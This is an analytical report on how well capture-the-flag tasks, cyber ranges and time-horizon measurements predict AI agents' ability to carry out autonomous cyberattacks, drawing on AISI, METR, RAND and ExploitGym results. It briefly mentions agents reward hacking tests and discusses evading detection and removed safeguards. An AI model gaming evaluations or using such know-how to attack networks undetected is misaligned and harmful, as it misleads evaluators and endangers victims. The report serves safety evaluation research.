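# How well tests on specified tasks predict what AI agents could do in real autonomous attacks

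## What a test task fixes and what a real operation leaves open

An AI agent is an AI model that repeatedly reads what has happened so far, chooses an action, such as a command to run on a computer, and receives the result. AI companies and government institutes want to know whether such an agent could cause serious harm without a person directing the steps, for instance by breaking into a company's network and stealing its data. They mostly test this with specified tasks, which have a stated goal, a fixed environment and an automatic check of success. A real attack is open-ended, so the agent has to choose its own intermediate goals, judge its own progress and cope with systems that nobody prepared for it. A test score can overestimate or underestimate what the agent would achieve in a real attack. Most of the evidence concerns cyberattacks.

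A model on its own only produces text. The software around it, the scaffold, passes its commands to a computer, returns the output and keeps a memory of earlier steps. A test of an agent measures the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, so the same model can score differently in different scaffolds. Evaluators set a token budget, a cap on how much text the model may read and write in one attempt (tokens are fragments of words). Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance through better tools, clearer prompts, larger budgets and the removal of safeguards that would make it refuse. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, having a capability, from performance, displaying it successfully. A failed test shows a lack of performance, but it is strong evidence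 of missing competence only if the evaluators tried hard to elicit the model's best performance.

### Capability, propensity and misuse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The conditions of a test are rarely those of an attack. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally distinguishes capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. A highly capable agent might never attack anything unless someone told it to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that proving a system can do a task is little help in predicting when it will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed.

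Autonomous harm capability is what an agent could achieve towards a harmful end with nobody steering it. Human-directed misuse raises a different question, which is how much more a person can do with a model's help. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial of this second question, in which 157 people worked on cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026.

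Confusing what an AI agent can do alone with what a person can do using AI leads to weak inferences. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) noted that leading models at the time scored around 50% or below on several cybersecurity benchmarks, while criminals were already using AI successfully. It attributed this to benchmarks missing complexities of real systems. That may be right, but a criminal who uses a model also supplies targets, judgement and corrections, so misuse can succeed even when the model's autonomous score is low and the benchmark is sound.

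### From quizzes to simulated networks

In 2023, most evaluations graded models' answers to questions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests models before their release, took a different approach. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how it moved from probing models in chat to capture-the-flag exercises, and then to simulations of multi-step attacks.

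A capture-the-flag exercise (CTF) is a security puzzle in which the player exploits a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. Security professionals and students compete in CTFs, so evaluators already had a human baseline, and a program can grade attempts by matching the string. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that the institute wanted more than CTFs because a flag is all or nothing and a typical CTF involves little exploration. A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines on which an attacker has to work through a chain of steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

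Evaluators keep using specified tasks, despite their limits, because the tasks are cheap and repeatable, and because old and new models can be tested under the same conditions. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt with a budget of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. Repetition matters because an agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The main alternative is a long assignment in the real world. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had one agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's store. The run cost about $1,000 and produced a single data point. The researchers concede that such exercises cannot cleanly rank models, since two runs of one agent may differ more than two agents do.

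### One challenge beside one intrusion

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges from four competitions. One of them, MOTP, imitates a website that asks for one-time passwords. The agent gets the server's address, an instruction to capture the flag and a copy of the site's source files. One file contains the administrator's username and password. Another contains a faulty comparison that accepts a true-or-false value in place of the one-time password. An agent that spots both flaws can log in, read the flag and submit it. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes a set-up in which the agent works in a sealed environment with a command line and Python, may submit up to three answers, and gets a score averaged over three runs.

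An attacker might have one employee's stolen password and want the company's customer records. Ghanem describes attacking a corporate network as a very open-ended, exploratory task. The attacker has to map the network without getting caught, and may chain several weaknesses together and still not reach the records.

| | The MOTP challenge | The intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One server, named in the instructions | An unknown number of machines, most of them irrelevant |
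| Goal | Return one string | Find records worth stealing and decide when to stop |
| Solution | Exists; a tested script proves it | May not exist |
| Feedback | Immediate and certain | The attacker must judge whether the data are genuine and complete |
| Retries | Free, from a clean start | A failed attempt may lock an account or warn the staff |
| Defender | None | Monitoring software and people who respond to it |
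| Consequences | None | Lost access, evidence left behind, damage to working systems |

Some exercises fit the left-hand column only in part. Attack/defence competitions include an opponent, and *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) used this format to compare agents as attackers and as defenders. Ranges add irrelevant machines and longer attack chains. But a typical CTF provides all seven conveniences, which fall under three headings: task ambiguity, long-horizon recovery and environment realism.

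### Task ambiguity

Task ambiguity is the share of the job that the agent has to define for itself. MOTP leaves almost none. *PACEbench* (2025) describes existing CTF benchmarks as working under a "presumption of guilt", because they point the agent at machines with known weaknesses. An agent that has found nothing after three hours on a CTF challenge should look harder, since the flaw must be there, but after three fruitless hours on a company's mail server, it may do better to leave the server alone. CTF scores therefore don't measure whether an agent can tell when to give up.

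Precision also makes a task easy to train for, which pushes scores above real ability. Kapoor and colleagues argue that developers can optimise for anything specific enough to grade automatically, so models may come to excel at test-like problems without the broader skill. Leaked answers also inflate scores. CTF players publish their solutions, and Cybench's challenges, which Zhang and colleagues chose partly because they were recent, date from 2022 to 2024. An agent may also raise its score through reward hacking, which means passing in a way the designer didn't intend.

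But a vague goal can also make an attack easier. A thief who cannot reach the customer database may settle for the email archive, while a capture-the-flag (CTF) task accepts only one string. Anthropic describes a customer-service test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Badly written tasks also lower scores. When a current model fails every one of many attempts at a task, Anthropic advises looking for a fault in the task before concluding that the agent lacks the ability.

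### Long-horizon recovery

Recovery means noticing that a step has failed, or that a belief is wrong, and getting back on course without human help. Short tests require little of it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) observes that over a long operation the surroundings change while the agent works, its stored assumptions go stale, and small disturbances build into larger failures. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified 6,967 mistakes by agents on long tasks. The largest group, at 45%, was mistakes in carrying out actions. Only about a third of these were original faults, and the rest followed from something that had gone wrong earlier. A test that ends after twenty minutes, or restarts from a clean state, hides most of these follow-on mistakes.

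Token budgets create the opposite bias, which can be large. Recovery uses tokens because the agent has to re-read, retry and check. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the computation an agent needs rises with the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. This lowers the measured time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human time) that a model completes with a given probability. For the best models on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, the horizon at 80% reliability was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure involves some extrapolation, as AISI puts the longest task in the suite at 12 hours, but the direction is clear. About 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when it raised the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens, which a criminal could afford at $10 an attempt.

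Simple scaffolds have a similar effect. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR spent two to three engineer-weeks adapting its scaffold to each of two models and used it nearly unchanged for the others, so it called its results a reasonable lower bound. Bengio and colleagues mention reports that outside groups' scaffolds drew more cyber capability from some models than pre-release tests had found.

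The budget results in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) draw on AISI's cyber tests, in which the agent learned whether it had succeeded. An agent with that signal can keep trying until something works. AISI suspects that extra computation helps most where agents can check their own work, and less where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. In a real intrusion, an agent can easily tell whether a password opens an account, but it gets very poor feedback on other things, such as whether anyone has noticed. So part of the gain from larger budgets should carry over to real attacks, and part probably depends on the test's scoring signal.

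### Environment realism

The typical CTF runs on a handful of Linux machines in a flat network, where every machine can reach the others and a quick scan reveals the layout. Ghanem lists what is missing: Windows computers, firewalls between departments, convincing false leads, the need to get data out after finding it, and above all monitoring. Ghanem would probably check first whether an agent can avoid detection, which few CTFs test.

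Ranges close part of this gap. The ones AISI used for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, still had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, and declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. How much the lack of defenders inflates a score therefore depends on the victim. Defenders could decide the outcome of an attack on a bank with a round-the-clock security team, but leaving them out of the test may hardly matter when the victim is a firm where nobody reads the logs.

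A test environment can also remove options that a real attacker would have. In early 2025, AISI started its ranges with the attacker already inside, reasoning that there are many ways to get in, and did not test whether an agent could then exploit employees. A real attacker can write to the accounts department and ask for a password. An agent that is good at deception but mediocre at breaking software would look weaker on such a range than it is.

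Some obstacles are harder to classify. Kapoor and colleagues count being stopped by a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) or a limit on requests as an incidental failure that makes agents look less capable than they are. This is fair if a person is available to help, but an agent working alone has to get past the CAPTCHA itself.

METR's study of software tasks offers a rough measure of how much such differences matter. The researchers rated tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", including changing surroundings, mistakes that cannot be undone and states that are hard to reset. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length alone would predict. If that trend continued, agents' success rate on a task scoring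 9 would be about 47 points lower than on an average test task of the same length. That figure is unreliable because it lies outside the data and because the researchers had picked properties they expected to trouble the models of the day. Messiness did not visibly slow improvement, at least in software work. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half.

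## How errors and recovery add up over a long operation

An intrusion into a company's network can take dozens of steps, most of which depend on earlier ones. Suppose that an agent succeeds at each step with the same probability p, that the steps are independent, and that a single failure ends the attempt. Its chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, so under these assumptions an agent with a 95% chance of success at each step would finish it about 19% of the time.

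Small differences in p have large effects over a chain of this length. The agent would complete the same 32 steps 3% of the time if p were 90%, and 72% of the time if p were 99%. Its chance of completing a chain falls to 50% at about 14 steps if p is 95%, 69 steps if p is 99% and 693 steps if p is 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that, because of this compounding, short tests may give a false impression of slowing progress. A rise in p from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete chains about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

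An agent may also notice and repair a failure. If it repairs a share r of its failed steps, the effective chance of success at each step rises from p to p + r(1 − p), so repairing half of them raises a 95% chance to 97.5%. But defenders may stop the agent. If they have a 2% chance of detecting it at each step, and detection ends the attack, the agent gets through 32 steps unnoticed only 52% of the time.

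| Share of failed steps repaired (p = 95%) | Chance of completing 32 steps | The same with a 2% chance of detection per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 10% |
| Half | 44% | 23% |
| Nine in ten | 85% | 45% |
| All | 100% | 52% |

Testing on a range without defenders gives roughly the figure in the middle column, which is nearly double the correct figure for a firm whose staff have a 2% chance of noticing the agent at each step. Failed actions may also be more likely than successful ones to alert staff. If every failure carried an extra 20% chance of raising the alarm, the 23% in the table would drop to about 20%.

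The inputs are illustrative, and real steps are not equally hard. Suppose a chain has 31 steps with a 99% success rate and one with a 20% success rate. The average is 96.5%, and if every step had that rate, the agent would complete the chain 32% of the time. The actual completion rate is 15%, because the agent must get past the hard step however well it does on the others. A real network may also have more than one way in. If two independent routes each have about a 19% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 35%.

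### Trying many targets

Some attackers don't care which company they break into. If an agent has a 5% chance of breaking into each of 30 companies, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. A 5% test score would therefore look reassuring to any one company, but not to a government responsible for all 30.

The 79% is too high if failures are correlated, so that failure at one target makes failure at the others more likely. The agent has the same skills and blind spots at every target. Suppose all 30 companies run the same software, and there is a 50% chance that the agent's methods work on it at all. If they do, the agent has a 10% chance at each company. The average chance per company is still 5%, but the chance of at least one success falls to 48%. In the extreme case, where one flaw decides the outcome everywhere, that chance is 5%.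 Defenders can increase the correlation by warning each other after the first attempts. Variation among targets does not have this effect by itself. If half of them cannot be breached and the agent has an independent 10% chance at each of the rest, the chance of at least one success is still about 79%.

The outcomes of repeated attempts at a single task are correlated. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, attempted tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a finding that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. So an attacker gains less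 from retrying than the simple formula, which assumes independent attempts, suggests. If GPT-5 solved the mixed third half the time, ten attempts at every task would raise its success rate from 50% to 67%, whereas ten independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would raise it to 99.9%. These figures don't measure how strongly an agent's failures at different companies are correlated, which must depend on how similar the companies' systems are.

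### How METR measures a time horizon

Real work rarely divides into equal steps, so METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt the task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It uses estimates for the rest. It then runs the agent six times on each task, with limits on tokens and time, and checks the runs for reward hacking.

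The next step is to fit a curve to the results. METR uses a logistic curve on the logarithm of human time, which amounts to this formula for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which P is one half, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which P is 80%.

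A two-hour horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent can keep running. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people do. METR does not count a set of separate jobs as one long task, and would treat 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same logic, trying one short attack on 1,000 companies requires only a short horizon.

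### A constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for METR's data. On this account an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a sample, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

P(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The ratios between horizons are also fixed. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about a seventieth, so an agent with a 12-hour half-life would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to ten minutes. Ord took the good fit as a hint that long tasks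 are chains in which any failed part makes the whole task fail, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

The data don't fully fit a constant failure rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to the prediction given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put models' 80% horizons at four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25, which is consistently below what a constant rate predicts. Human results depart further from a constant rate. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which under a constant rate implies 6% success at 12 hours, but they managed over 20%. They may be better than models at correcting earlier errors, although Ord points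 out that pooling people of different ability would also flatten the curve.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

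Zhao reviews later analyses that fitted curves allowing the failure rate to change during a task. These analyses found that the rate fell as the task went on. Ord accepted this in 2026, writing that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life".

The choice of curve matters most for long operations. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, both formulas give it a 50% chance of completing an operation that would take an expert 12 hours. For an operation that would take an expert 100 hours, the half-life formula gives it a 0.3% chance, while METR's formula gives it 11%, with β set to 1 so that the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

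### Does the failure rate fall or rise?

A falling failure rate would help an attacker, since an agent that had survived the first ten hours would be less likely to fail in the next ten. Zhao shows that horizon curves cannot establish that the rate falls. If each task has its own constant failure rate, high for some tasks and low for others, success drops quickly at first, as the agent fails the tasks with high rates. It then drops slowly, because nearly all the long tasks the agent still completes have low rates. The curve looks as if the agent becomes less likely to fail as it goes, even though the rate within each task stays constant. When Zhao simulated constant rates with varied difficulty, the standard fit returned a shape value of 0.53, where 1 means a constant rate and anything lower means a falling one.

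Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed in all four runs of a task as in one run of a task four times as long. The task length at which all four runs succeed half the time should then be a quarter of the ordinary horizon, even if tasks vary in difficulty, as long as that variation is unrelated to length. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's runs, which found that the ordinary horizon was only about 2.3 or 2.4 times that length. Taken at face value, this suggests that the failure rate rises during a task.

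So the same data has supported constant, falling and rising rates. The case for a rising rate also depends on assuming that the opening of a long task is as hard as the same work set as a short task. METR's data can't be used to test this because each task has only one length, so Zhao built an experiment that varied the length while keeping the opening the same.

### Experiments on long runs

The task was a chain of small calculations. The model received a starting number and two lists, and at each step it had to multiply its last result by one listed number and add another. Every correct result was a single digit, so no step was hard. The 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. Zhao ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons in writing before it answers, eight times on each of 100 chains at both lengths.

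The first 24 steps were identical in the short and long versions, but the share of runs that got them right fell by 15.5 percentage points, from 697 of 800 on the short version to 573 of 800 on the long one. Three repeats on fresh chains gave falls of 14.0, 12.8 and 9.5 points. For a second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the share fell by 31.5 points on the first 48 steps when the task grew from 48 steps to 96.

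The later steps went much worse. Under Ord's rule, the share of runs that get all 48 steps right should be the square of the short version's success rate, or 76%. Zhao's results for the first set of chains imply that the share was at most 22%. Within the long runs alone, errors also built up faster in the second half than in the first, on both models.

Most of the loss in accuracy on the first 24 steps came from the length of the input. In the repeat that separated the causes, the longer lists lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, though they added only 144 tokens. Asking for more steps lowered it by 1.3 points, and a sentence added to the instructions in some versions raised it slightly. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the loss. Mistakes carried over from earlier steps explained only part of the drop. When Zhao wrote out every calculation in full, so that no step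 used an earlier result, the longer task still lowered accuracy on the shared steps by about 3.6 points, compared with 9.5 when steps depended on earlier results.

Sinha and colleagues studied a different mechanism. They gave models the plan and all the knowledge needed for a long task, so the main remaining source of error was carrying out the plan. Accuracy still fell as the task went on, and models made more mistakes when the text in front of them contained their own earlier errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. This effect violates the assumption that steps are independent. Because p drops after the first failure, an early error that the agent does not repair reduces the chance of success on later steps more than pⁿ accounts for. Self-conditioning also fits the finding in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* that most of agents' execution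 mistakes followed from earlier ones.

Larger models were just as prone to self-conditioning as smaller ones, but models that think before answering were less prone to it and could carry out much longer tasks in one go. Such models have since become the norm. METR's researchers saw a similar improvement when they compared 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with 32 by a later model. GPT-4 tended to repeat actions that had not worked, while the later model adapted to its mistakes far more. However, both models in Zhao's experiments still lost accuracy on longer tasks, even though they think before answering.

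It is unclear how much this affects today's strongest agents. Zhao's models are small, and they had to produce one long answer without tools or any sign that a step was wrong. An agent inside a network usually gets an error message when a command fails, and it can keep notes. Its record of scans and commands also grows by far more than 144 tokens. The experiments are still evidence against raising a success rate from short exercises to the power of n. When the models had no chance to recover, that calculation gave a figure more than three times too high.

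### METR's latest horizons

On METR's software tasks, the 50% horizon grew from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. Both figures are from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes the second from METR's data file. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March considered that forecast much too conservative.

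By May, METR's tasks were too short to measure the best models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, METR presented results from a new round of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the new round added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that models remained weaker where the work called for judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

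The horizon has also been growing faster. In March 2025, METR first estimated that it doubled every seven months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calculates from METR's results that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to the pace on AISI's own cyber tasks. Faisal puts the latest doubling time at 3.6 months.

The trend is much more certain than any single horizon estimate. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the interval is so wide because METR had few very long tasks, human times for these were more often guesses, and the model was close to solving everything in the suite. Under the half-life formula, a horizon of 5.3 hours gives a 7% chance of success on a 20-hour task and a horizon of 66 hours gives 81%, so the measurement hardly narrows down how likely the model is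 to complete a task of that length.

Choices in the analysis matter more as models approach the ceiling. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new figures fell within the old confidence intervals. In March, METR (2026) explained that fixing a modelling mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, then examined the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

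METR says its human times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project, because the people it hires start each task without background. It suggests treating these times as what a new employee or freelancer would need. METR also says its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and it expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

METR publishes no time horizon above 80% reliability. A 99% horizon would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the trend at 50% and 80%, but its original study could not measure even a 95% horizon with confidence. This gap hardly matters for a criminal with thousands of possible victims, who can use an agent that usually fails, but an attacker with one chance at a well-defended network needs higher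 reliability than METR has been able to measure.

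## Capture-the-flag exercises and cyber time horizons

METR's time horizons are based mostly on software work. AISI has applied a similar method to hacking, using a collection of CTF tasks that it calls its narrow cyber suite. The results show that agents have improved quickly at isolated attack skills. The best agents pass nearly all of the tasks, which limits what the suite can still measure.

### How AISI builds the suite

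Each task is a self-contained set-up with a weakness that the agent has to find and exploit. The tasks cover skills such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The full suite has 96 tasks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute uses 70 of these tasks to compare new models with old ones, sorted by the experience a person would typically need.

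| Level | Typical experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

To calculate time horizons, AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The agent runs in a simple scaffold and may use up to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI focuses on the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. AISI says this figure applies only to tasks similar to those in the suite.

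### Doubling times

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when models that reason before answering emerged. The horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and about 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. The trend is based on only a small number of models, but the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out one model at a time.

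Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trend lines. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its newest results, for the autumn 2026 models, come from a simulated network instead of the narrow suite. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run.

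Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, measured cyber horizons separately in a study with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the horizons Lyptus measured have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus put the 50% horizon of two leading early-2026 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, at roughly three hours with a budget of two million tokens. That figure can't be compared directly with AISI's horizons, which use an 80% threshold and different tasks. But both groups found a doubling time of around half a year or less since 2024, and this finding is better established than any one model's horizon.

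### The suite reaches its ceiling

In early 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks, and AISI reports that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens.

The suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Within the 2.5-million-token cap, Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and also completed the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. Evaluators can't locate an 80% horizon if success rates hardly fall anywhere in the suite. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons at all.

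Six tasks would be weak evidence even if the model had failed some of them. If the six were a random sample of the eight-to-twelve-hour tasks that experts might write, a model that can solve 80% of such tasks would solve all six about 26% of the time (0.8⁶), and a model that can solve only 61% would do so about 5% of the time. Running each task several times doesn't help much, because a model that solves a task once will usually solve it again. AISI accepts that a larger sample of long tasks could raise or lower its estimates. It also has few measurements of how long humans take on these six.

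Task length may no longer be what limits the best models. Mythos Preview passed every long task, but it failed about a quarter of its attempts at expert-level tasks, even though it had twenty times as many tokens for those. The two results may come from different versions of the model, because AISI had received a newer and stronger one by the time it reported on the long tasks. Still, the comparison fits Fithian's finding that the time humans need for a task is an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI models.

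David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, claims that its agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing, so Slater has an interest in making this claim, but AISI's results are consistent with it.

Saturated tests also make models look more alike than they are. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics of Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview pointed to GPT-5.5, which matches it on a range of cyber benchmarks. If both models solve almost everything in a test, the test is too easy to show whether one is more capable.

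### What the token cap hides

AISI keeps the cap at 2.5 million tokens because this makes old and new models comparable and leaves enough failures to calculate a horizon. It acknowledges that the cap and the simple scaffold understate what models can do. On its ranges, it allows up to 100 million tokens and expects performance would still improve with more.

The understatement can be large. In the AISI comparison above, a budget of 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' 80% horizon about sevenfold, to 14 hours. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus gave the model 10 million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed. Some of this gain may come from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens, since Lyptus reran only the failures.

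A fixed cap probably also makes progress look slower. AISI finds that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets. If so, the gap between capped and uncapped performance has widened, and the uncapped horizon has been doubling faster than the published one.

The choice of tasks, by contrast, can make time horizons overstate what an agent could do in a real attack. AISI says its narrow tasks cover only some of the capabilities relevant to real attacks. An agent can therefore have a very long horizon even if it is very bad at exploring a network or avoiding detection.

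We can't assume that the two biases roughly cancel. Raising the cap shows how many more tasks of the same kind an agent can solve, but it doesn't test skills that those tasks don't require. An agent with a 14-hour horizon on CTF tasks might still set off an alarm in the first ten minutes of an intrusion. If the victim has no alarms, the cap may be the larger source of error, in which case the published horizon would be too low.

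### RAND's study of novices and agents

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an agent changes what an unskilled person could do. It started from an earlier RAND study, apparently the 157-person trial mentioned above, in which novices and more technical participants attempted CTF challenges. Participants had eight hours for the harder challenges and could consult the leading chatbots of August 2025. The AI assistance made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

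The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only to work around processes that had hung.

The contrast is striking, but the models were newer and also carried out the attack themselves instead of advising a person, so the study can't show how much each change contributed. It also didn't test novices using Claude Code. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install the program could get the same results. That is plausible because the prompts were so simple, although a novice would also have to recognise when a process had hung.

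They go further and argue that unskilled novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. This follows fairly directly for an exposed machine with a known flaw, which closely resembles a CTF challenge, but less directly for a company network, where the flaw may give access to nothing valuable.

In the study, one AI model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. Leftover progress of this kind inflates the second model's score in an evaluation. It is also a risk in real networks, because a victim who cleans up badly after one attack makes the next one easier.

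Sperisen and colleagues conclude that CTFs may be close to saturation, and that evaluators should therefore test agents against active defenders, who can detect and respond to attacks. They note that AI may be strengthening defenders too, which attacker-only tests don't measure. They concede that tests with defenders are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. Scores from different organisations would therefore be hard to compare. AISI has reached a similar view and plans cyber ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response.

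### ExploitGym

Harder tasks offer another way past the ceiling. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) presents 898 tasks built from flaws in real software. The flaws are in ordinary programs from 161 projects (520 tasks), the engine that runs JavaScript in Chromium-based browsers (185), and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system (193). The agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. That input may only crash the program. The agent has to turn it into a working exploit, which here means running code with privileges the agent isn't supposed to have.

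The agent can reach a hidden flag only by running such code, so capturing the flag proves that the exploit works. An AI judge then reads the record of the attempt to check that the agent used the flaw it was given. On 58 attempts that human experts had also labelled, one judge agreed with the experts every time and another agreed on 56. Each agent had one attempt per task, with a two-hour limit. The researchers disabled the models' deployment-time safeguards and, in the main experiment, switched off the standard defences that make flaws harder to exploit. They then reran each agent's successes with the defences on.

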